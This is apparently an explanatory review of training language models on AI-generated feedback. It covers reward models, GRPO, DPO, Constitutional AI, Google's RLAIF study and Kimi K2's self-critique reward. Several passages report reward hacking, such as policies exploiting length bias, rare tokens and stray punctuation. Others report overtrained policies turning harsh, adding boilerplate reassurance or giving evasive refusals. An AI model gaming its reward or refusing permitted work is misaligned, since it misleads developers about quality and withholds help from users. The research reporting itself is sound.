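# Training AI systems on AI-generated feedback: whether better reward signals improve models over repeated rounds

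## How a model's judgement becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions as an assistant, in a second stage called post-training. Much of this stage uses feedback. The model writes answers, each answer gets a rating, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT, people rate the answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model, or sometimes the same one, rates them.

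Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Supporters of AI feedback also hope it can improve models over repeated rounds. A better judge could give more accurate feedback and so train a better model, which might then be a better judge in the next round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, which human raters may be unable to give. Any test of this hope has to consider how the judge's output is used to update the model's weights, because each training method passes on a different part of that output.

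### One prompt, four answers

Take the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon has phases". The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies the field's terms to text: the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. Because each token is drawn at random according to those probabilities, the same prompt can yield different answers. Suppose the policy writes four answers, labelled A, B, C and D.

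The answers now go to an AI judge, meaning any model whose verdict on an output serves as feedback. Some judges are ordinary language models prompted with grading instructions. Yuan and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to write a short justification and then award up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Other judges are reward models, which are language models with a modified last layer that outputs a single number. Developers train them on comparisons between answers. Say the judge gives A four points, B three, C two and D one.

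An algorithm then updates the policy. One round consists of generating, judging and updating, and where the method allows, developers update or replace the judge before the next round. The judge's verdict can be used in the policy update in three ways: as a label for training a reward model, as the reward itself, or to mark the preferred answer in a pair.

### Labels that train a reward model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, show the judge a text and two candidate responses and ask which is better. They take the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than just its reply, and rescale them to sum to one. Because the order of the responses can affect the result, they run every pair in both orders and average the probabilities. If response A gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60% for A and 40% for the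 other response.

A reward model learns from many such labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 4 and B scores 3, the formula gives A a 73% chance of beating B. If D scores 1, A has a 95% chance of beating D. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 100 points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. For A against B, the loss is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won. A soft label of 60 to 40 moves the gap towards 0.41, which the formula converts to a 60% probability.

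Here, the reward model learns only from the judge's labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the step as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. If these probabilities differ systematically, more AI labels will teach the reward model the difference more precisely, not correct it.

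### Scores used directly as reward

The intermediate model is optional. In a second method from Lee and colleagues, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They again use the judge's probabilities, multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. If the judge puts 20% on a six, 50% on a seven and 30% on an eight, the score is 7.1. They then rescale scores to run from −1 to 1, so the algorithm receives about 0.36.

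Some tasks need no judge. A verifiable reward comes from checking an output against a known answer or a test. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. Such checks are common in mathematics and programming but scarce for tasks like explaining the Moon's phases. For some of these tasks, an AI judge can score the output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request for five obscure museum artefacts. Anyone could check its criterion that the response include exactly five artefacts, but other criteria require taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity.

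### The objective and its penalty

Whether the number comes from a reward model or straight from a prompted judge, the usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the policy from before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart and is zero when they agree. The coefficient β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. With β at 0.1, an answer that is 20 times as likely under π as under π_ref loses about 0.30 points.

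Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this KL penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy close to outputs like those in the reward model's training data, the only ones the reward model scores accurately, and without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate a known result that the best policy under this objective takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by e raised to the power r/β, and rescales. A one-point advantage in score therefore multiplies an answer's relative odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The formula applies equally to points that an answer deserves and points that the judge awarded by mistake, so a weak penalty (a small β) amplifies the judge's errors.

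### Comparing answers within a group

The objective does not specify how to turn four scores into an update. A common answer is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on proximal policy optimisation, which trains a further large model to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that model and uses the other answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. Each answer's advantage is

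$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

where r_i is the answer's own score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in its group. The four scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so A's advantage is +1.34, B's +0.45, C's −0.45 and D's −1.34. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and it clips the size of each step. When the judge scores only the finished answer, every token in A receives the same +1.34, including any false sentence that A happens to contain.

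If a judge scores all four answers too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean therefore removes the error. The policy learns nothing from four equal scores. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a correct answer count for more when few others in the group are correct. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 answers per question. If the reward is 1 or 0 and half the answers earn a 1, each of those has an advantage of 1; if only one answer earns it, its advantage is 7.9. Lambert describes a variant without the division, which reduces the influence of questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong, but also gives less weight to a rare success on a hard problem. If an AI judge replaced the answer key and mistakenly marked one answer correct on a question the policy cannot solve, that answer would also have an advantage of 7.9.

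*DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty to this update with a coefficient of 0.04. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which scores mathematical answers with a rule-based checker, omits it. Omitting it makes some sense because a rule that compares final answers, unlike a reward model, does not depend on the policy's outputs staying close to any training data.

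### Preferred pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues observed that if a reward determines the best policy, then one can work backwards from a policy to the reward it would be best for. That implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to it meet. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that acts on the policy directly:

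$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The symbols y_w and y_l stand for the winning and losing answers, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley-Terry. Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the most weight on pairs where the policy's implied reward is currently higher for the loser.

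Yuan and colleagues build their pairs much as in the Moon example. The policy writes four answers and grades each one three times, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair unless they tie. In the Moon example, the training set would record that A beat D, but not the three-point margin or anything about B and C. DPO therefore uses less of the judge's output than GRPO does, and errors in scoring the middle answers don't affect it as long as the judge still identifies the best and worst answers correctly.

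### What changes between rounds

As the policy changes, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model was trained on. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. Developers can retrain it. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* collects fresh outputs from the current policy, continues training the reward model on them with 10% of older data mixed in, and resets the reference copy to the current policy. Because of this reset, the KL penalty limits drift within each round but not the total drift over many rounds.

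Lee and colleagues see an advantage in direct scoring because a prompted judge needs no retraining, though its competence also stays the same. DPO can also run in rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes an iterative form in which the current policy writes new answers each round and a judge labels them. Yuan and colleagues let the policy act as its own judge, which is called self-rewarding. Any update to the policy then changes the judge too, and can make it better or worse at judging.

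### When the score and the quality part ways

These methods all optimise the judge's score as a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising that score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeating rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

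Overoptimisation occurs when the judge's score keeps rising during training after true quality has begun to fall. Detecting it requires a gold standard, the measure an experiment treats as the truth, such as a known answer or a stronger judge that took no part in training. Lambert shows a case from 2022 in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy scores higher with the judge even on new prompts, but the judge's score is a flawed measure of quality.

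AI judges may be more exposed to this than their consistency suggests. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are biased but not very noisy. Noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a steady bias remains, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

### The argument for compounding gains

Supporters rarely write the case for repeated improvement out in full. Set out in steps, it runs:

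1. Judging an output is easier than producing a good one.
2. A more accurate judge picks better outputs.
3. Training on those picks improves the policy.
4. An improved policy yields a better judge, or better data for training one.
5. So the gains accumulate over rounds.

The idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one predates language-model judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes this of human evaluators, but only for "many tasks". There, "easier" means requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something like the difference in complexity theory between checking a solution and finding one. The paper makes an exception for yes-or-no answers, which take as much knowledge to grade as to produce unless they come with an explanation. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies the idea to models,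 suggesting that an evaluator trained on easier problems could help a generator with harder ones. The natural test is to have one model both solve and grade the same problems, one type of task at a time. The graded answers should include the model's own, since the misconception that caused a mistake may also keep the model from detecting it.

Researchers can test whether more accurate judges pick better outputs by having different judges choose from the same set of answers, then comparing their choices against a gold standard. The result depends heavily on how accuracy is measured, because a judge that often agrees with people on ordinary pairs of answers may still be bad at telling apart a policy's best few.

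A judge that picks the better answers might still train a poor policy, for instance if the update rewards the length of those answers rather than their content. To test whether better judges produce better policies, researchers can train identical copies of a policy, each with a different judge, and then evaluate every copy using a measure independent of all the judges. A copy trained on random verdicts would help as a control, because some of the improvement may come from training of any kind.

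Self-rewarding methods assume that a better policy will also be a better judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) summarises the expectation that each iteration should improve both the model's answers and its judging, and that the better judging should then produce better preference data. Yuan and colleagues test whether judging improves by counting, before and after each round, how often the model orders two answers as human raters did on a fixed set of examples. The equivalent check for a separate reward model is to retrain it once on the old policy's outputs and once on the new policy's, and see which version judges better.

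Even if all of this holds in one round, the total improvement over repeated rounds depends on the size of each round's gain. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first round's gain. Yuan and colleagues expect that the effect "likely saturates in real-world settings". Distinguishing slow saturation from compounding requires more than two or three rounds, as well as a comparison run that uses the same number of updates but keeps the judge fixed.

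## What developers have built and reported

According to Lee and colleagues, work on RLAIF began in 2022 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking outputs as harmful. They hoped that AI systems could eventually help supervise models that perform at or above human level, provided that the supervisor's ability rises in proportion to that of the model it supervises and that the supervisor stays aligned with its developers' goals. Their experiment ran for one round with a fixed judge, so it provides evidence only about the early steps of the argument for compounding gains.

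### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues replaced harm labels with a "constitution" of short principles in plain English. They began with a model that Anthropic had already trained on human feedback solely to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. The researchers gathered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers; people wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, the model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The model goes through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random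 from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts so that the new model would stay useful.

The critiques mattered less than one would expect from the design. Reward models trained on human feedback scored the answers higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness after each revision. But large models scored about the same when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. The researchers also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. At that size, most of the reduction in harm seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content, whether or not the model had correctly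 identified the fault.

The second stage uses AI preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. A separate judge, usually a pretrained model with no assistant training, receives both answers and one randomly drawn principle, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The judge's probabilities for the two options become a soft label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. People therefore still defined what counted as helpful, and human feedback had shaped the model that wrote the revisions.

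In one variant, the judge reasons step by step before it chooses. This made large models markedly more accurate on 438 test comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. However, the reasoning also pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the reward model's scores for two answers, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Training went better with the restricted labels, which kept the judge's choice but removed most of its confidence, so a policy's training depends on the judge's confidence as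 well as its accuracy in picking winners.

Crowdworkers then held open-ended conversations with pairs of models and chose between their replies, making about 18,400 comparisons. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. Models trained on AI harm labels scored higher on harmlessness than models trained on human harm labels, and not much lower on helpfulness. They almost never evaded a sensitive question, whereas the earlier models often gave stock refusals.

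A change in instructions confounds this comparison of human and AI judgement. For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the earlier human harm labels had no such instruction, and the researchers believe those labels rewarded evasion. The old models were therefore trained to one standard and tested on another, while Anthropic had designed the new method specifically to avoid evasive answers. The result is good evidence that developers can change a training objective quickly by rewriting a few sentences, but weaker evidence that an AI judge recognises harm better than people do.

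Bai and colleagues also saw overoptimisation. Policies that trained for too long became overly harsh, or added boilerplate reassurance to most hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One such policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly said no, then told the user they were valued exactly as they were. After noticing these problems, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and labelled with all 16 principles instead of one. Both changes seemed to help, though the researchers judged the effect on behaviour largely by reading outputs.

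### Google's comparison with human feedback

Anthropic mixed human and AI labels, so its experiment could not show whether AI labels can replace human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested this by training a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on human preference labels in one run and on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L in another. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The baseline was the same small model after only supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers.

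For summaries, human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the AI-feedback and human-feedback policies was statistically significant, and raters had no clear preference when they compared the two directly. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately and found 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline.

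Part of the advantage over the baseline came from length. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, while those from human and AI feedback averaged 161 and 164. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then asked it for the win rate at equal length. This is a rough correction, as they acknowledge, but it takes away more than half of the margin above 50% in the main summarisation comparisons:

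| Summarisation: first policy against second | Raw win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| AI feedback from a judge of the policy's size, against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct scoring against AI feedback from a judge of the policy's size | 60% | 56% |

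The finding that AI feedback can match human feedback holds after the correction. In 2026, the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cited the study as showing this for summarisation and dialogue, at much lower cost. Lee and colleagues put the cost in 2023 at $0.06 per AI label, against $0.67 per human label.

The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 L with a judge of the policy's own size, agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. The small judge was also very sensitive to position, choosing the same slot in 56% of pairs after the two summaries swapped places. Yet the policy trained on its labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large judge. After the length correction, both win rates were 59%.

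In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues found a visible effect from a much smaller difference in the judge's agreement with people. They prompted the same large judge in two ways. A basic prompt gave 76.1% agreement, and a detailed prompt with step-by-step reasoning gave 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. Yet the reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels was more accurate on held-out human preferences, at 77.9% compared with 74.2% for the detailed prompt. Choosing the more accurate reward model would therefore have meant choosing the one that trained the worse policy. Lee and colleagues caution that this compares only two policies, and they conclude that the way to assess a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the outcome.

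Direct scoring, in which the prompted judge supplies the reward itself, did better than training a reward model on the same small judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model may lose information when it learns from the labels and become outdated as the policy changes, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time. They call this a strict case of self-improvement. The judge stayed frozen while the policy changed, so the result supports the claim that a model's own judgement can train it for one round. It doesn't show whether the improved policy would have been a better judge.

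Some details limit how far the findings generalise. On another dataset, of preferences collected at Stanford, neither human nor AI feedback meaningfully improved the model once length was taken into account. For summarisation, combining AI and human labels worked no better than using human labels alone. The process also relied on human judgement. To choose each final policy, the researchers picked four high-scoring checkpoints, used a language model to compare their outputs with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. This selection would probably have removed a policy that had gone badly wrong before any rater saw it. The researchers also stripped stray full stops and spaces from the ends of summaries, which they suspected came from reward hacking.

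### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

By 2024, developers of open models commonly fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the second stage confounds the effect of adding feedback with the effect of learning from GPT-4 for the first time. The model might have learned just as much if GPT-4 had written the example answers.

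They tested this with a fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations, and with base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the feedback runs, they first fine-tuned a base model on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, the judge compared the teacher's answer with the fine-tuned model's, and they used DPO to train the model on the judge's preferences. In the imitation runs, they fine-tuned the base model on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. They then measured how often each model's output beat an older OpenAI model's on 805 instructions.

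When GPT-3.5 was the teacher and GPT-4 the judge, training with feedback beat imitating GPT-3.5 alone for every base model, usually by more than ten percentage points. But models that only imitated GPT-4 matched or beat the feedback-trained models in every case. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

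The paper is unclear about how much of the usual gain this explains. Its abstract attributes the improvement "virtually entirely" to the mismatch between teacher and judge, while the caption to its main chart says "partly". The measurements support the conclusion that, where a stronger model is available, having it write answers is at least as good as having it grade them. They don't show that the grades were uninformative, since the grades did help the models that had learned from GPT-3.5.

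The finding is stronger because the same model, with the same prompt, served as both training judge and final evaluator, which should have given an advantage to policies trained on its preferences. But an AI evaluator may also rate text that resembles its own more highly, which would have helped the models that imitated it.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and a weak student's around the 40th. The researchers sampled 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labelled each pair according to the true reward, and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then computed the best policy under that reward model, with β at 0.1. The student improved but stayed well below a policy that copied the teacher. Accurate labels could not make up for the student's lack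 of exploration. It almost never produced an excellent answer, so the pairs contained none to prefer, and the update could only multiply a probability that was already close to zero.

The choice of base model mattered too. When the researchers swapped the preference data of two models of similar size, each model's win rate changed by only 2.6 percentage points. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% after training on preferences over Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. A better judge or better training pairs would not have been enough to close the gap between the two models.

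The critique applies most strongly to developers who borrow a stronger model. A company that already has the best available model has no better teacher to imitate, so the relevant question is whether feedback works without one. Google's dialogue experiment tested this, because the starting policy was also the judge. Google's summarisation results are more open to the critique. The baseline had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those human-written ones 79% of the time. In Sharma and colleagues' terms, the experiment paired a weak teacher with a strong judge. Comparing the AI-feedback policy with one trained to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries would show how much the feedback itself contributed.

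### Kimi K2 and the self-critique reward

These studies use AI feedback in place of human preference labels. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the same prompted judges now also evaluate finished models, and more recently they have scored outputs against rubrics so that reinforcement learning can be applied to tasks with no checkable answer. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes this practice in unusual detail.

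Moonshot used AI judges at many points in K2's training. Before reinforcement learning, it simulated users, tools and tasks to produce examples of a model using software tools, drawing on more than 3,000 real tools and over 20,000 invented ones. A judge checked each attempt against a rubric for the task, and only successful attempts went into the training data. During reinforcement learning, programs verified requirements such as a length limit, a judge assessed requirements that took interpretation, and a further check looked for cases where the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. A separately trained judge looked for factual claims that the context did not support. For code, the reward came from running tests.

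For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judges itself. Kimi's announcement of the model gives the example of writing a research report. The procedure has four parts:

1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so that it starts out as a competent judge.
2. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
3. K2, acting as judge, ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics express general values, such as clarity, natural conversation and the avoidance of flattery. Others exist to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write further ones for particular kinds of prompt.
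4. Meanwhile, the policy's current attempts at tasks with checkable answers supply data for updating the judge.

The fourth part addresses two weaknesses in the argument for compounding gains. A fixed judge can become less reliable as the model changes, and a self-rewarding model with no outside check can reinforce its own mistakes. K2's training continually adds information from mathematics answers and test results, which do not depend on the model's own judgments. Moonshot expects that training the judge on checkable problems will also make it better at judging essays and advice.

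The method depends on that transfer. Some of the required skills overlap, since finding a contradiction in a research report resembles finding an error in a proof. Judging fiction also requires taste, which is a different skill, and there is no answer key to show when the judge has begun to favour a mannerism. K2 can also weigh most of the rubrics against its own prior preferences, which lets it adapt to new kinds of output but could also strengthen those preferences.

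The ranking feeds into a different update from GRPO. For K answers with rewards r_i and mean reward r̄, Moonshot minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers and τ sets how far the new policy may move from it. The squared term reaches zero when an answer's probability has changed by a factor of e raised to the power (r_i − r̄)/τ. With the Moon example's scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and τ set to 1, training pushes answer A towards about 4.5 times its old probability and answer D towards about 0.22 times. Unlike GRPO, the formula does not divide by the standard deviation, so an AI judge that exaggerates the gaps between answers causes larger updates. Moonshot also sets a maximum length for each type of task and penalises answers that exceed it, which blocks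 one familiar way of pleasing a judge.

Moonshot credits the whole self-critique process with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and the understanding of users' intentions, but its description of the method gives no figures for them. The finished model, K2, won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model picks the winner. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. The human votes are the more valuable check, because an AI evaluator may share the training judge's preferences. But both results also reflect pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, the tool-use examples, the checkable tasks and the length limits, so they don't isolate the effect of self-critique.

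Developers could separate these effects with an ablation, in which they train two versions that differ in a single component and compare them. Moonshot did this for an unrelated part of K2, a technique that keeps numbers inside the network from growing too large. It trained two small models, one with the technique and one without, and found a negligible effect on how well they predicted text. A similar test of the judge would compare two otherwise identical policies, one with a judge that keeps learning from checkable tasks and one with a judge frozen at the start. If human readers preferred the first policy's essays, that would support the transfer that Moonshot describes. A third policy trained only on checkable tasks would show whether judging essays helped at all. Without such comparisons, a strong final model doesn't show whether the self-critique reward helped a great deal, did nothing,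 or did slight harm that other parts of the training made up for.

Comparing successive Moonshot models doesn't show whether better reward signals compound over repeated rounds, because each release also changed many other things. Moonshot followed K2 with *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which added joint training on text and images and a system that splits a task among many agents working at once. It then released *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot reports that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and attributes this to changes in architecture, training methods and data.

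### Rubrics, checkers and the choice of judge

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), researchers at China Telecom and Fudan University, describe a rubric-based method that fixes the criteria for each prompt before the model being trained writes an answer. They reason that a judge asked only for an overall score has to work out what the prompt required again for every answer. In their system, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit requirements, such as word limits or forbidden phrases, into short programs. The same rubric and programs are then used to judge every answer to that prompt.

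The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. A judge marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or unmet, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the weighted average gives the rubric score s_r. The programs' pass rate gives s_c. The judge also grades the answer as a whole out of ten, and dividing by ten gives s_g. When a prompt has requirements that a program can check, the reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

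Suppose the Moon prompt also set a limit of 150 words. An answer fully meets the criterion on the cause of the phases, which has weight 3, and partly meets the one on suitable language, which has weight 1, so its rubric score is 0.875. The judge gives it seven out of ten overall. With α at 1, the reward is 0.86 if the answer keeps to the limit and 0.53 if it does not. A program counts the words, so persuasive writing cannot affect that check, but the other two scores still depend on the AI judge.

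Weng and colleagues first measured how well this reward ranks existing answers. They used RewardBench v2, which tests whether a judge picks the better answer. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 80.0 alone and 85.1 with the rubrics and programs. An older, weaker judge gained more, rising from 66.3 to 78.1. The judges' weights did not change, so the gains came from a clearer specification of the task.

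Weng and colleagues then trained four policies on 13,000 prompts for about 800 steps each. The average over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The largest single gain was on creative writing, where the smallest Qwen policy went from 59.4 to 79.8. On two benchmarks of precise instruction-following, all four policies improved, by 2.1 to 12.1 points. Programs check the instructions on those two benchmarks, so a judge's taste can't inflate the scores. But the programs used in training rewarded much the same skill, so some of the improvement may owe little to AI feedback. Weng and colleagues report from ablations that the rubrics, the overall grade and the programs supply complementary information.

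Sharma and colleagues' question also applies here, because GPT-5 wrote the rubrics and another company's recent model did the judging. The figures before and after training show that the policies improved, but not whether imitating good answers from those same stronger models would have achieved as much. The judge also stayed the same throughout, so this too is evidence about a single round.

Companies also use this approach. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which both train large models in China, as signs that rubrics, programs and generative reward models have become relevant to large-scale post-training. A generative reward model writes out its assessment as text instead of returning only a number. Developers can inspect this text, but a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

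Public leaderboards have also proved an unreliable guide for developers choosing a reward model. The *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes making this choice for a language model specialised in Southeast Asian languages and e-commerce. The team found that some reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench, including ArmoRM, did poorly in its own tests. It blamed the benchmark's small size and uneven data. The team instead measured best-of-N accuracy, in which a model writes N answers to a problem with a known solution, the reward model scores them, and the test records how often the top-scoring answer is correct. This comes closer to how a reward model is used in training, where it has to identify the best of several answers from the same policy.

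The team's best-of-N problems were mainly mathematical because their answers could be checked. A reward model chosen this way could still be poor at recognising a kind reply or a good story. The team considered both the leaderboard and its in-house tests in making the final choice. The report's account of the selection doesn't include a trial that used each candidate reward model to train a separate policy.

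## Mathematical analysis of what makes a reward signal useful

Developers usually compare reward models by how often they pick the better of two answers. Google's summarisation experiment gave one reason to doubt this measure, because the reward model that agreed more often with people trained the worse policy. In a starker case from *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges with similar benchmark scores supervised the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate training runs. The policy's reward rose steadily in both runs, but its performance on other tests kept improving under one judge and fell under the other. Mathematical work since 2025 helps explain how this can happen.

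Part of the difficulty is that a "more precise" judge can mean at least five things:

- It ranks more pairs of answers in the right order.
- It separates good answers from bad ones by a wider margin.
- It uses a finer scale, such as 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail.
- Its verdicts contain less random noise.
- It is accurate on the answers that the policy actually writes, and not just on a benchmark's.

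A judge can improve in one of these respects while getting worse in another, and they affect training differently.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give formal definitions of ranking and separation. Let r be the judge's score and r_G the gold standard's. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the two put in the same order:

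$$\text{acc}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\text{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the orders match and 0 otherwise. D is the source of the pairs, which might be a benchmark or the policy itself. Reward variance always depends on the policy:

$$\text{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

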